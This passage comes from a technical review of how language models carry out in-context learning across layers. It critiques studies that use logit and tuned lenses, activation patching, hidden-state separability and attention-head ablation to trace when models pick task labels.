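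The Jacobian lens looks better suited than the tuned lens to finding a word such as "sentiment" in the middle layers, because that word names the task but isn't the next token. Its advantage for ranking labels is less clear, because its average includes effects on later positions. "Positive" could therefore rank highly because the model is disposed to produce it at some later point rather than as the next token. The readings are also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers.

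The Jacobian lens also misses some of the information that guides the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for an adjective, the model supplied one, but "adjective" appeared in the readings only when they asked for the part of speech. When they removed the ten strongest Jacobian-lens directions across a band of layers, scores on sentiment classification and on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, barely changed. A label's high rank in those layers would therefore be weak evidence that the model needs it there to answer.

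### Frequent tokens in the early layers

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens on GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B. They first gave the models English Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. In Pythia, the ten most frequent tokens of the corpus made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer but only about a third of the final predictions. Roughly 80% of those early guesses changed by the last layer. Top guesses at the first layer that were outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens almost always changed. Determiners such as "the" first reached rank 1 around layer 5 in Pythia and Llama 3, while nouns, verbs and adjectives first reached it closer to layer 20.

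Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models start with statistical guesses and refine them as they take in the context. However, the lens could produce much of this pattern by itself. If an early hidden state carried no information about the next token, a trained lens could do no better than predict the model's average output, which ranks a very frequent token first.

Gupta and colleagues ran two checks for a bias towards frequent tokens in the lens itself. The lens's average probabilities matched those of the final layer, and "the" still often ranked first in early layers after they cut its weight in the lens's training by a factor of 1,000. They also argue that a biased lens would favour frequent tokens at every layer. However, the lens may simply fall back on average probabilities where the hidden state is uninformative. It would then match the final layer's averages and favour frequent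 tokens only at those layers, so the first check and the argument don't exclude this explanation. The retraining is stronger evidence, though it covers only one word. With the plain logit lens, rare tokens dominate the early layers instead, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to that lens's failure to decode those layers.

A label's early rank under the tuned lens partly reflects how common the word is. If "positive" is more frequent than "negative", it may rank higher at layer 2 regardless of the review's sentiment.

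### Answer options after four demonstrations

For questions with fixed options, Gupta and colleagues gave the same four models four demonstrations and a query. The tasks were MMLU, film-review sentiment, inference between sentences, and MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases. At every layer, they averaged each option's rank over the queries. The valid options usually reached the top of the ranking within the first half of the layers. After that, Pythia's top-ranked letter on MMLU kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, Pythia ranked "positive" highest on average until the last layer.

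These curves are better evidence that the options rise than of when the model chooses between them. They average over favourable and hostile reviews, so "positive" can lead the average while "negative" already leads on many hostile reviews. Finding the layer where the model chooses would require separate curves for the correct and wrong labels. The tests also didn't include prompts without demonstrations. MMLU questions already list the letters A to D, so those letters might have risen without any examples.

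In a causal test, Gupta and colleagues saved the hidden state at the answer position of a sentiment prompt and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed an MMLU question. When they inserted it in Pythia's early layers, the model still answered with a letter. When they inserted it after a transition near the middle of the model, it answered "positive" or "negative". The transition happened close to the layer where the valid options first filled all the top ranks according to the tuned lens.

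The experiment shows by what depth the hidden state at the answer position encodes which label set to use. It can't show that the model chooses a label from that set later, because a hidden state that already encoded the final answer "positive" would also make the model answer with a sentiment label.

For Llama 3-8B, the transition appeared later with the tuned lens than with patching. In one sentiment example, two versions of "positive", with and without a leading space, held the top two ranks at layers 25 and 26 (of 32, counting from 0). "Neutral", which was not an option, came second at layers 27 and 28, and "negative" did not reach second place until layer 29. On MMLU, a lowercase letter sometimes took the place of an option. A measure that requires the top ranks to contain exactly the valid tokens can therefore miss that a model has already narrowed the answer to a few related words.

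### A choice that precedes the rise of the letters

Wiegreffe and colleagues ran the patching experiment that tests the choice. They used instruction-tuned versions of Olmo 7B (32 layers), Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers). The questions came from MMLU, from HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, and from a simple colour-copying task. Prompts had zero or three demonstrations. For questions that the model answered correctly, they made a second version with the right answer under a different letter, such as B instead of A. They then copied the hidden state at the answer position from one version to the other.

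In Olmo, the patch decisively changed the answer from layer 24 onwards, but under the logit lens the chosen letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29. The hidden state therefore determined the answer a few layers before the largest increases in the letter's score, and using ranks alone would have placed the choice at too late a layer.

They also replaced A/B/C/D with Q/Z/R/X in both the questions and the demonstrations. Olmo still gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D at first, then switched abruptly to Q, Z, R and X at layer 29. Qwen switched at layer 23. With the digits 1 to 4 as labels, the probabilities of A to D stayed negligible.

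Patching between prompts that label the options with letters and prompts that label them with digits, with the correct answer in the same position, took effect at layer 29 of Olmo. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the correct option and layer 29 the symbol at that position. If so, Olmo selects an option before it selects the label set, the reverse of the two-stage order. Multiple-choice prompts may favour this sequence because, unlike the film-review prompt, they list the options, so a position in the list can represent an answer.

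Adding three demonstrations to a prompt that had none raised the scores of all the letters in layers 29 to 31, and raised the chosen letter's score so much that it took nearly all the probability. Accuracy was similar without the demonstrations. The label set rose and the margin widened in the same late layers, which is another departure from two successive stages. At layer 29, the feed-forward block raised all the options by about the same amount while attention separated them, so in Olmo the two effects are easier to distinguish by component than by layer.

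These results come from questions that the models answered correctly, and the scores come from the plain logit lens. The tuned lens might have given the letters better ranks in the early layers, so these results provide little evidence about whether the letters were already predictable there.

### Ranking four options only against each other

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, also used the logit lens but ranked only the four options. They tested instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama, Granite and Mistral models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four datasets. Their description of the method mentions no demonstrations. They followed the option that each model finally chose and defined the hard decision layer as the one where its average rank improves most:

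$$l_{\text{HDL}} = \arg\max_l\left[\overline{\mathrm{rank}}_{l-1}(1) - \overline{\mathrm{rank}}_l(1)\right],$$

where the 1 in brackets marks the option that ranks first at the output. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, but their description makes the intended meaning clear.)

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Qwen's accuracy jumped from 26% to 87% at layer 25 of 36 and ended at 86%. Llama went from 24% to 63% at layer 18 of 32 and then reached 80%. Granite went from 30% to 56% at layer 32 of 40 and ended at 72%. Before the jump, all three were close to the 25% expected from guessing.

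Qwen's eventual answer had an average rank of 1.01 after the jump, which supports an abrupt choice in that model. The name fits Llama less well, because Llama gained another 17 points in later layers and its largest step came at layer 23 instead of 18 on the graduate-level questions of SuperGPQA. Every model has such a layer by definition, since some step is always the largest, so the size of the step is more informative than its existence.

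When only the four options are ranked against each other, their ranks add up to ten at every layer, whether the letters are at the top of the full vocabulary or 40,000 places down. This method measures which option the model chooses, but it cannot show whether the four options rise together in the vocabulary, or whether they had already risen before the choice.

### Controls for a rank study

A label's rank can rise for several reasons other than the demonstrations. One control is to track words that match the labels in frequency and part of speech but have no role in the task. If "positive" and "serious" both move from rank 5,000 to rank 500, the model or the lens has raised the ranks of a broad class of adjectives. A second control is to run the same query without demonstrations.

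Label ranks at early layers need to be read with both a tuned lens and the logit lens, to show which results depend on the decoding method. A causal test needs activation patching both between prompts with different label sets and between prompts with the same labels but different correct answers.

| Study | Demonstrations | Frequency-matched words | Prompt without demonstrations | Tuned lens | Causal test |
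|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 4 | No | No | Yes | Patches between label sets |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues | 0 or 3 | No | Yes | No | Patches between correct answers and between label sets |
| Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | None mentioned | No | The only condition | No | No |

None of the three studies includes frequency-matched words as a control. Wiegreffe and colleagues plot the highest-scoring token outside the label set, which shows when the letters reach the top but not whether similar tokens rise with them. Their Q/Z/R/X prompts come closer to such a control. In Olmo, A to D rose even when neither the question nor the demonstrations used them as labels, so the demonstrations can't fully explain why familiar answer letters rise on an ordinary multiple-choice prompt.

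## Label directions at the answer position, with and without demonstrations

In their work on hidden-state geometry, Yang and colleagues measured separability and alignment at the answer position to test the account that separation comes early and alignment comes later. Separability is how well a flat boundary can divide the hidden states of queries from different classes, and alignment is how closely that division follows the difference between the labels' unembedding vectors.

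They tested seven models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on six main datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), TREC (question types), SUBJ (subjective or objective sentences), and SNLI, RTE and CB (inference between sentences). The prompts had eight randomly chosen demonstrations by default. Most of the reported results come from Llama2-70B, which has 80 layers.

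### How a model can separate the classes and still answer wrongly

Suppose each query belongs to class $A$ or class $B$, and $h_i$ is the hidden state at the answer position for query $i$. For a direction $u$ of length 1, Yang and colleagues define separability as the share of the $n$ queries that fall on the correct side of a boundary perpendicular to $u$:

$$S(u) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\big|\{i \in A : u \cdot h_i \ge 0\}\big| + \big|\{i \in B : u \cdot h_i < 0\}\big|\Big).$$

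The maximum separability $S^*$ is the highest value that any direction achieves. Their theorem is that, for final-layer hidden states,

$$\mathrm{Acc} \le S^*,$$

where an answer counts as correct only if the right label outscores every other token in the vocabulary.

If the prediction is restricted to the two labels, it is $A$ whenever $(u_A - u_B) \cdot h_i \ge 0$, where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the labels' unembedding vectors. Accuracy then equals the separability along the direction of $u_A - u_B$, which can't exceed the maximum over all directions. Allowing other tokens as predictions can only turn correct answers into wrong ones.

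Accuracy reaches $S^*$ if $u_A - u_B$ points in a direction that achieves $S^*$ and at least one of the two labels outscores every non-label token on every query. These conditions are slightly stricter than necessary. For instance, accuracy doesn't fall if a full stop outscores both labels on a query that the model would have got wrong anyway. For tasks with more than two labels, the upper bound is a weighted average of the maximum separability of each pair of labels.

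A small example shows how far accuracy can fall below the bound. Let each hidden state have two entries, $x$ and $y$. Two favourable reviews produce $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, and two hostile ones produce $(-2, 1)$ and $(-2, -1)$. The sign of $x$ separates the classes perfectly, so $S^* = 1$. But if the unembedding vector of "positive" is $(0, 1)$ and that of "negative" is $(0, -1)$, "positive" gets the higher logit whenever $y$ is above zero. This happens for one review in each class, so accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

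Suppose a later layer adds the value of $x$ to $y$. The favourable reviews move to $(2, 3)$ and $(2, 1)$, and the hostile ones to $(-2, -1)$ and $(-2, -3)$. The model now labels all four correctly, although the classes are no more separable than before.

Even then, accuracy over the whole vocabulary would be zero if a full stop outscored both labels on every review. Accuracy in the theorem therefore depends both on ranking the labels above other tokens and on choosing correctly between them.

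### Separability and alignment across the layers

Finding the best direction exactly is impractical, so Yang and colleagues trained a logistic classifier, which draws a flat boundary, on half of the hidden states at each layer and used its accuracy on the other half as the separability score. Unlike the label scores, the classifier can shift its boundary away from the origin, so this accuracy only approximates $S^*$.

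They measured alignment in several ways. Output alignment is the accuracy of the logit lens over the whole vocabulary. The other measures concern the label difference:

- the share of the hidden states' variance that lies along it;
- the distance between the class means along it, divided by the spread within the classes;
- the product of these two;
- the cosine similarity between the label difference and the two directions in which the hidden states vary most.

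In the two-entry example, the layer that adds $x$ to $y$ raises the variance share from 20% to 56% and the scaled distance between the means from 0 to 4. The distance is more informative because it takes the true classes into account. The variance share would rise even if a layer made the scores of "positive" and "negative" vary widely for reasons unrelated to sentiment.

With demonstrations, separability climbed in the early layers while the label-difference measures stayed low. Separability then levelled off, and the label-difference measures rose sharply. The number of directions with substantial variance first grew and then shrank. Without demonstrations, separability reached nearly the same level, but alignment rose much less and the number of directions kept growing. The other six models showed similar patterns.

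Llama2-70B's accuracy, averaged over the six datasets, was 80.57% with eight demonstrations and 0.24% without any. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model separates queries by meaning with or without demonstrations, and that demonstrations improve its answers mainly by improving alignment. Going from 4 to 24 demonstrations barely changed separability but steadily improved alignment. Choosing demonstrations similar to the query also raised accuracy and alignment.

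Most of the early separation here comes from the text of the query itself, whereas under the two-stage claim the shallow layers take in what the task and its labels mean from the demonstrations. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) also reports that models separate texts linearly by meaning across many domains, although that separation became more pronounced in deeper layers.

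However, the prompts without demonstrations contained some information about the task. Every SST-2 query ended in "Sentiment:", and the SUBJ and TREC queries ended in "Type:". The word "Sentiment" alone may have helped the model separate praise from complaint. A prompt that ended in a bare arrow would be a stricter test of how much separation the review produces by itself.

The 80-point accuracy gap also overstates how much the demonstrations help the model choose between labels, because this scoring counts every answer outside the label set as an error. But without demonstrations, the class means were closer together along the label difference, relative to the spread. The demonstrations therefore seem to improve the separation between the labels' scores and also move labels to the top of the ranking. Accuracy within the label set would show how large the improvement in separation is.

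These curves cannot establish that the model uses the early separation to make its late choice. A classifier might find a difference between praise and complaint that the later layers don't use, just as it might separate comedies from thrillers, a distinction irrelevant to the sentiment task. Late attention heads could also collect the sentiment again from the words of the review, without using what the early layers stored at the answer position. Testing whether the model uses the early separation would require removing the separating direction from the hidden state at the end of the early stage and checking whether the model still chose correctly.

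### The words along the main directions

To interpret the change in alignment, Yang and colleagues scored the vocabulary against the directions in which the SST-2 hidden states varied most. At layer 20 of Llama2-70B, this produced tokens unrelated to sentiment, but at layer 21, "negative" came second. They describe it as the second most probable token, but their lists for other datasets contain ten tokens from the top ten directions, so "second" may refer to the second-strongest direction rather than a label rank of 2 on any particular review.

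This method can also miss a rise that the labels share, because Yang and colleagues' formulas for these directions first subtract the average hidden state over all queries. If a layer raised "positive" and "negative" by the same amount on every review, the subtraction would remove the whole effect. The appearance of "negative" at layer 21 therefore suggests that the reviews had begun to differ along a direction related to the labels, but it doesn't show whether both labels had already risen.

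The depth of the shift depended on the task. The label "Location" appeared at layer 19 on TREC, "True" at layer 23 on CB, and "objective" only at layer 52 on SUBJ. The later stage therefore began between about a quarter and nearly two-thirds of the way through the model. Averaging the curves over six datasets hides much of this variation. Layer 21 of 80 is in the first third of the model, so "late" describes the order of the two changes better than their depth.

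Replacing the labels with symbols separated the meaning of an answer from the token that the model had to produce. For SNLI, Yang and colleagues changed "true", "maybe" and "false" to @, # and ! in the demonstrations. "False" still came first in the list at layer 24, even though no demonstration used it as a label. The symbols did not appear until layer 45, and ordinary label words still appeared alongside them near the end of the model. The delay was similar for SST-2, where "positive" appeared at layer 25 and "@" at layer 41.

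Yang and colleagues describe the true labels as suddenly dominant at layer 24 of the SNLI test, which is a strong description given that "False" was the only label word among the ten tokens listed. Still, words that the model associates with the judgement from training clearly appeared about 20 layers before the symbols it had to use. Wiegreffe and colleagues saw a comparable delay when Olmo first favoured A to D and then switched to Q, Z, R and X.

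In a study of label ranks, the first answer words to rise may therefore be outside the label set. A researcher who tracked only @, # and ! could wrongly conclude that the model did nothing relevant to the answer before layer 45. Symbol labels also lowered accuracy and weakened the late rise in alignment, which Yang and colleagues attribute partly to continuing competition from the ordinary words.

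Yang and colleagues then compared consecutive layers to find which directions each layer kept or weakened. Most layers after the shift kept directions related to the labels and weakened unrelated ones. The last layers partly reversed this. For example, layer 80 weakened the directions for "subject" in SUBJ and "false" in CB, but kept the one for "maybe", another CB label. On SST-2, logit lens accuracy dropped slightly near the end. They connect the reversal with earlier findings that late layers tend to encode frequent words with little meaning. A label can thus rank higher some layers before the output than at the output.

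If weakening unrelated directions helps the model answer, removing them by hand should help too. Yang and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions, added the average hidden state back and applied the unembedding. Accuracy rose by more than 10 points, especially in layers just after the shift. On the two-label tasks, keeping a single direction sometimes worked as well as keeping ten, or better. On TREC, keeping only one or two lowered accuracy at every layer. Both results fit the geometry, since one direction is enough to tell two labels apart, while the differences between TREC's six labels can span five dimensions.

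### Removing attention heads

The curves describe hidden states without changing them, so Yang and colleagues also disabled groups of attention heads. They picked previous-token heads by how strongly each attended from every token to the one just before it, using the queries alone. They picked induction heads by how strongly each attended from the answer position to the demonstrations' label tokens, without checking that the head copied those labels.

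They set the outputs of the top 10% of heads of each kind to zero. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of other heads chosen at random. The table gives accuracy over the whole vocabulary, averaged across the datasets.

| Model | Intact | Without previous-token heads | Without induction heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 75.13% | 10.59% | 0.70% | 48.15% |
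| Llama2-13B | 74.79% | 23.19% | 1.16% | 73.49% |
| Llama2-70B | 80.57% | 33.11% | 2.50% | 79.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 76.20% | 31.49% | 0.00% | 47.86% |
| Llama3-70B | 81.09% | 26.89% | 0.92% | 77.89% |
| Gemma-2B | 66.16% | 16.24% | 1.20% | 36.48% |
| Gemma-7B | 79.06% | 25.60% | 5.66% | 40.82% |

In Llama2-70B, removing the previous-token heads substantially lowered separability and brought the class means closer along the label difference. Removing the induction heads left separability largely intact but sharply lowered every measure of alignment. Yang and colleagues infer that previous-token heads help encode how queries differ, and that induction heads later bring in the demonstrations' labels.

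The random control is weaker evidence of a specific effect in four of the seven models, because removing random heads lowered accuracy by 27 to 38 points in Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and both Gemma models. In Gemma-7B, removing previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 53 points and removing random heads lowered it by 38, so most of the 53-point loss might not be specific to previous-token heads. The effect of induction heads is easier to distinguish from general damage, because accuracy without them fell below 6% in every model.

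The figure of 2.50% is far below the 38.9% average that a model would get by guessing uniformly among the valid labels (50% on the three two-label datasets, 33% on the two with three labels and 17% on TREC). If Llama2-70B had kept answering with valid labels, it would have had to choose the wrong one almost every time. On a two-label task, that would require distinguishing the classes very well and then reversing the answers. Disabling heads is unlikely to cause such a reversal, let alone in all seven models.

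Much more likely, the model almost stopped producing the required label tokens. If its valid answers were correct as often as random guesses, about 6% of its answers would have been valid. Yang and colleagues don't report that share, so this is an inference. Without demonstrations, the intact model also scored far below guessing, at 0.24%.

A score near zero doesn't show how the labels ranked. After the warm review, "positive" might have dropped to rank 2 or rank 2,000, and it might still have ranked above "negative". The loss of alignment suggests that the model also got worse at choosing between the labels, but only a score restricted to the label set could measure that directly. The 33.11% without previous-token heads is also ambiguous, because it could come from guessing among valid labels or from a mixture of invalid answers and valid ones that were right more often than chance.

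Yang and colleagues repeated the ablation in Llama2-70B without demonstrations. Removing previous-token heads again lowered separability and alignment, while removing induction heads had practically no effect, since they had no labels to attend to. This supports their view that the early separation is part of how the model processes text in general.

Another test asked for the professions of famous people, with prompts such as "Taylor Swift is a:". When the four demonstrations all came from other professions, so that none contained the right label, Llama2-70B answered 57.78% of the prompts correctly, compared with 78.89% when at least one demonstration had the right profession. Without the right label in the demonstrations, removing the model's induction heads reduced accuracy to 37.78%, and removing its previous-token heads reduced it to 1.11%.

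Copying the correct label token from a demonstration can't explain these answers. Induction heads might instead make a whole family of words more likely, so that attending to "actor" and "writer" also helps "singer". The name alone could also suggest the profession, and Yang and colleagues don't report a version of this test without demonstrations. Induction heads didn't play the smaller role in every model. In Llama2-13B, removing either kind of head reduced accuracy to zero, and in Llama3-8B, removing induction heads did more damage than removing previous-token heads.

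### Separating tasks instead of classes

Demonstrations matter more in the early layers when the task can't be inferred from the query alone. In *From Compression to Expansion*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave a model the same query under different tasks. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *From Compression to Expression*. For a query such as "c", the right answer is "c" if the demonstrations copy letters, "d" if they give the next letter and "C" if they capitalise. Two other letter tasks asked for the previous letter and the letter two places later, and five more tasks asked for properties of a list, such as its first item or its length. By default, they used DeepSeek-Coder-7B with 15 demonstrations per prompt and 100 prompts per task.

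They measured how tightly the hidden states at the answer position cluster by task. For task $t$, let $\bar h_t$ be the mean hidden state and $\mathrm{var}_t$ the average squared distance from it. Their measure, called task-distance normalised variance, is

$$\mathrm{TDNV} = \sum_{t}\sum_{t' \neq t} \frac{\mathrm{var}_t + \mathrm{var}_{t'}}{2\,\|\bar h_t - \bar h_{t'}\|^2}.$$

A low value means that prompts for the same task have similar hidden states and that the hidden states for different tasks are far apart. With two tasks, variances of 1 and means 2 units apart, the value is 0.5. If the means are 4 units apart, it falls to 0.125.

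The measure first fell with depth and then rose. Logit-lens accuracy began to climb near the measure's lowest point. The hidden state from that depth also worked best as a task vector, which makes a model perform the task when inserted into a prompt without demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues interpret the fall as the model compressing the demonstrations into a representation of the task, and the rise as the model applying that task to the query. The same U shape appeared in several transformer families and in Mamba, which doesn't use attention. A model with random weights had a flat curve, and the U shape developed during training.

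Adding new demonstrations lowered the measure at every layer, whereas repeating old ones changed little. In a simplified one-layer attention model, Jiang and colleagues show that the average output with $K$ demonstrations is

$$\mathbb{E}[h(K)] = \frac{1}{K+1}\,\mathbb{E}[h(0)] + \frac{K}{K+1}\,\mathbb{E}[h(\infty)].$$

With 15 demonstrations, the average output has moved 94% of the way from its starting value to its limit, so further examples change it little. In the middle layers of the real model, the task means approached their estimated limit at roughly the same rate.

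Both studies find that the hidden state becomes organised in an early stage, but that the logit lens can decode the answer well only in a later one. Both also find that more demonstrations improve the representation that leads to the answer. The early stages concern different information. Yang and colleagues compare queries from different classes within one task, and demonstrations add little to the separation between classes. Jiang and colleagues compare tasks, and when every task has the same query, only the demonstrations can separate them. Both kinds of separation could occur at the answer position in the same layers.

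The letter tasks also depend more on the pairs than the film-review prompt does. The words "positive" and "negative" identify a sentiment task even when the pairs are random, but a list of lower-case letters doesn't show whether the rule is to copy or to move one place along the alphabet. Accordingly, the U shape disappeared when Jiang and colleagues made all the pairs random, although performance remained good with up to 40% of them wrong. By Pan and colleagues' definition, identifying most of these tasks requires task learning.

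Because the query is fixed, each letter task has only one right answer. Clustering by task is therefore also clustering by answer, and a low value doesn't distinguish "give the next letter" from "say d". The task-vector test helps to resolve this. Jiang and colleagues extracted the vector with a dummy query and used it on a different one, so the vector must hold more than a single answer. They attribute the later rise to the model processing the query, but all prompts for a letter task share one query, so differences between queries can't spread that task's hidden states. The remaining differences between demonstrations might spread them, or the tasks might move closer together.

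A middle stage of compression may not be specific to in-context learning either. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano et al., 2026) proposes that language models in general mix information broadly in early layers, compress their computation in the middle and refine selectively at the end. The test with random pairs doesn't rule out such a general effect. Without consistent pairs, the tasks' average hidden states differ little, so the measure could lose its dip even if each task's hidden states still became more similar in the middle layers. Plotting the variance within tasks and the distance between tasks separately would show which one produces the U shape.

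## What the demonstrations' label tokens store

A demonstration's label token can't use information from the query, so its information about the task must come from that demonstration, earlier ones or training. Wang and colleagues call these label tokens anchors because, in their account, the tokens store the information that the shallow layers gather.

### Ranking a word that names the task

In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues apply the logit lens at a demonstration's label token and look up the rank of a word that names the task. Their measure, peak inverse rank, keeps the best result from any layer:

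$$\mathrm{PIR} = \max_l \frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_l(t)},$$

where $t$ is the task word and the rank is over the whole vocabulary. A value of 1 means that the word ranked first at some layer. If its best rank was 2, the value is 0.5, and if its best rank was 100, the value is 0.01.

In the paper's main example, the prompt pairs France with Paris and Germany with Berlin, then asks about Italy. At the token "Berlin", the word "capital" reaches an inverse rank of 1, the top rank, at layer 17 of Llama-2-7B. Replacing "Paris" with "bar" and "Berlin" with "foo" reduced the inverse rank of "capital" at "foo" to about 0. An inverse rank can't be exactly 0, and ranks of 500 and 20,000 look much the same on a plot of this measure.

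Layer 17 is just past the middle of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, so calling it "shallow" would be misleading. "Capital" is also not a candidate answer, so its rank at "Berlin" doesn't show how "Rome", "Paris" and "Berlin" rank at the answer position.

The high rank of "capital" is still informative, because the next token after "Berlin" in the prompt is "Word", and "capital" would be an odd continuation. But the high rank may come mostly from the word "Berlin". Zhao and colleagues got a value of 1 even with a single demonstration, which only paired Germany with Berlin. Replacing "Berlin" with "foo" removes both the task and the capital city. A stricter control would keep "Berlin" and change the task, for instance by pairing Marlene Dietrich with Berlin in a list of birthplaces.

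Another of their tests comes closer to this. In a prompt that pairs objects with colours, they labelled "lime" either "green" or "gold". The value for "color" was lower at "gold" than at "green", although both words name colours. The pairing therefore seems to affect the value, unless "gold" suggests "color" less strongly because it also names a metal.

### Which tasks passed the test

To decide which tasks a model recognises, Zhao and colleagues ran one prompt per dataset through Llama-2-7B, each with a single correct demonstration.

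| Dataset | Label token | Word they ranked there | Peak inverse rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | Berlin | capital | 1 |
| Colours of objects | Red | color | 1 |
| SST-2, film reviews | negative | positive | 1 |
| TREC, question types | Human | question | Close to 0 |
| EmoContext, emotions in messages | others | emotion | Close to 0 |

SST-2 counted as a recognised task by a different standard from the rest. The word "sentiment" did not stand out at the label "negative", so the study ranked the other label, "positive", instead. But "positive" might rank highly after "negative" in many texts, because the two opposites often occur together. The study didn't try the same substitution on TREC, where "Location" might have ranked highly at "Human". The division into recognised and unrecognised tasks therefore depends partly on which word the study ranked.

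They then tested eight models, from GPT-2 XL to Falcon-40B, on both groups of datasets. In some prompts they included a demonstration similar to the query, usually the query itself with a label attached. This gave four cases:

| Task recognised | Similar demonstration | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Relied on training and on the similar demonstration's label |
| Yes | No | Did much better with one demonstration than with only an instruction, but gained little from more |
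| No | No | Tended to give the label of the first demonstration |
| No | Yes | Mostly copied the similar demonstration's label |

On recognised tasks, attaching a wrong label to the copy of the query made the models less accurate than having no similar demonstration. Smaller models tended to repeat the wrong label, and larger ones to keep the answer they had learned in training. This is compatible with the finding that large models follow flipped labels more readily, because a prompt full of flipped labels sets out a consistent new rule, while one wrong label among six demonstrations is an exception.

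Zhao and colleagues argue that recognition and similarity are independent. As evidence, they report that the task word stayed near 0 on TREC and EmoContext even when the demonstration was a copy of the query. However, the label token comes before the query, so the architecture guarantees that its hidden state can't depend on how similar the demonstration is to the query. The datasets also differ in their number of labels, since the unrecognised ones have four and six, and SST-2 has two.

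Demonstrations can help even when the value is low. Reuters-21578, a collection of news stories that the researchers sorted into eight classes, also failed the test. Yet Llama-2-13B's accuracy on it rose from 2% with one demonstration to 83.56% with twelve, counting an answer as correct only if the right label outscored every other token. They attribute such gains to the greater chance, with more demonstrations, of including one that resembles the query. The model may also have represented the task in a form that no single word names.

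### Task words that the raw states don't show

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for such hidden information in *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings*. They gave Mistral-7B prompts that each contained 16 film reviews labelled with arbitrary digits, such as 0 for a hostile review and 3 for a favourable one. When they decoded the model's hidden states with the logit lens, they got fragments such as "unge" and "Aires", with no clear sentiment words at any of its 32 layers. This matches the near-zero value for "capital" at "foo".

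They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the states vary most. When they scored the vocabulary against these directions, much as Yang and colleagues did, sentiment words appeared. At layer 15, the strongest component gave "negative", "unhappy" and "harsh", and another gave "positive", "praise" and "warm". To find this layer automatically, they asked the model to list words related to the task and computed, for each component $p$,

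$$s(p) = \max_{t \in T}\; \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, p)_t,$$

where $T$ is the list of task words and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. The score peaked at layer 15.

Most of each raw state is the same for every review, which can obscure the sentiment information in it. The analysis subtracts this shared part, so a peak inverse rank near 0 doesn't prove that a hidden state lacks information about the task.

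Sentiment words in a component are still weaker evidence than a stored rule would be. They show that the states for favourable and hostile reviews differ, but not that the model connects praise with 3 and complaint with 0, which it must do to label the next review.

The demonstrations mattered, because without them the main components at layer 15 gave mostly unrelated fragments. But Yang and colleagues found that a classifier could separate the classes nearly as well without demonstrations. Both results can be true because a classifier can use a direction that accounts for very little of the variation. Demonstrations might make sentiment one of the main differences between states that already encoded it.

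Sun and colleagues are less clear about which token positions these readings come from. They refer to the hidden states of "predicted tokens" in one place and of "labels/predictions" in another. From layer 22 onwards, the components gave number words such as "zero". A digit is a plausible next token at the answer position, but not after a demonstration's label. The readings therefore probably come from the answer position, at least in the later layers, and are weaker evidence of what label tokens store than Sun and colleagues suggest.

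At layer 22, only one of the 20 highest-ranked tokens was a number, while in the last layer almost all of the top tokens were numbers. But the accuracy of a probe on the hidden states had already peaked at layer 20. The information needed to choose an answer was therefore available before digits as a group reached the top, which is the reverse of the two-stage order. However, the probe may have detected the review's sentiment rather than the chosen digit. In that case, the result fits the account in which the classes separate early and line up with the labels later.

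### Finding the heads that use the stored pairs

Sun and colleagues tested whether the sentiment component affects the answer by adding varying amounts of the "negative" component to the hidden state at layer 15. The logit of the label for hostile reviews rose from about 14.3 to 16.5, while the logit of the other label fell from about 16.5 to 14.4. Their mean stayed near 15.4, so the component mainly changed the difference between the two logits.

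Sun and colleagues' patching method uses the same component to find the attention heads involved. They shifted the original activations along this component, whereas ordinary activation patching needs a second prompt that differs from the original in the right way. They then ran the model with one head's activation taken from the shifted version and all other activations unchanged, and recorded the percentage change in the correct label's logit. They repeated this for every head and averaged the results over 100 prompts.

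About 5% of the heads had a noticeable effect, most of them in layers 18 and 19. The largest effect was a 6% drop in the correct label's logit. Because the measure covers only that label, it would also pick out a head that supported both labels equally.

A further experiment tested whether the important heads control the choice between labels or only promote labels in general. These heads attended mainly to the demonstrations' label tokens, and most of all to those whose class matched the query. For a query that called a film terrible, one head attended more to "bar", the label of an earlier hostile review, than to "foo". Sun and colleagues swapped the attention weights between the two classes, so that "foo" received the weight "bar" would have had. With 20 heads swapped, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 11%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The heads still attended to labels as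 much as before, so most of the errors were probably the opposite label. In Mistral-7B, these heads evidently control which label the model chooses.

The reversal was weaker in other models. Swapping 18 heads left Llama 3 8B at about 50%, and swapping 50 heads left Qwen2-72B at 64%. Those swaps removed much of the information the models used to choose an answer, but didn't reverse the answers.

Sun and colleagues also blocked attention from each demonstration's input to its label. In Mistral-7B, accuracy fell as the block reached deeper layers, dropping to 55.63% at layer 17, compared with 97.35% when they blocked random connections. So when the labels are arbitrary, the model depends on each label token receiving information about the review before it. This result is more direct evidence than the lists of sentiment words that label tokens store this information.

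### Encoding, merging and retrieving

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, describe how that information could reach the label tokens and then the answer. They propose three steps:

1. The model encodes each input at the token just before its label.
2. It merges this encoding into the label token.
3. At the answer position, it retrieves labels whose merged encodings resemble the query and copies them.

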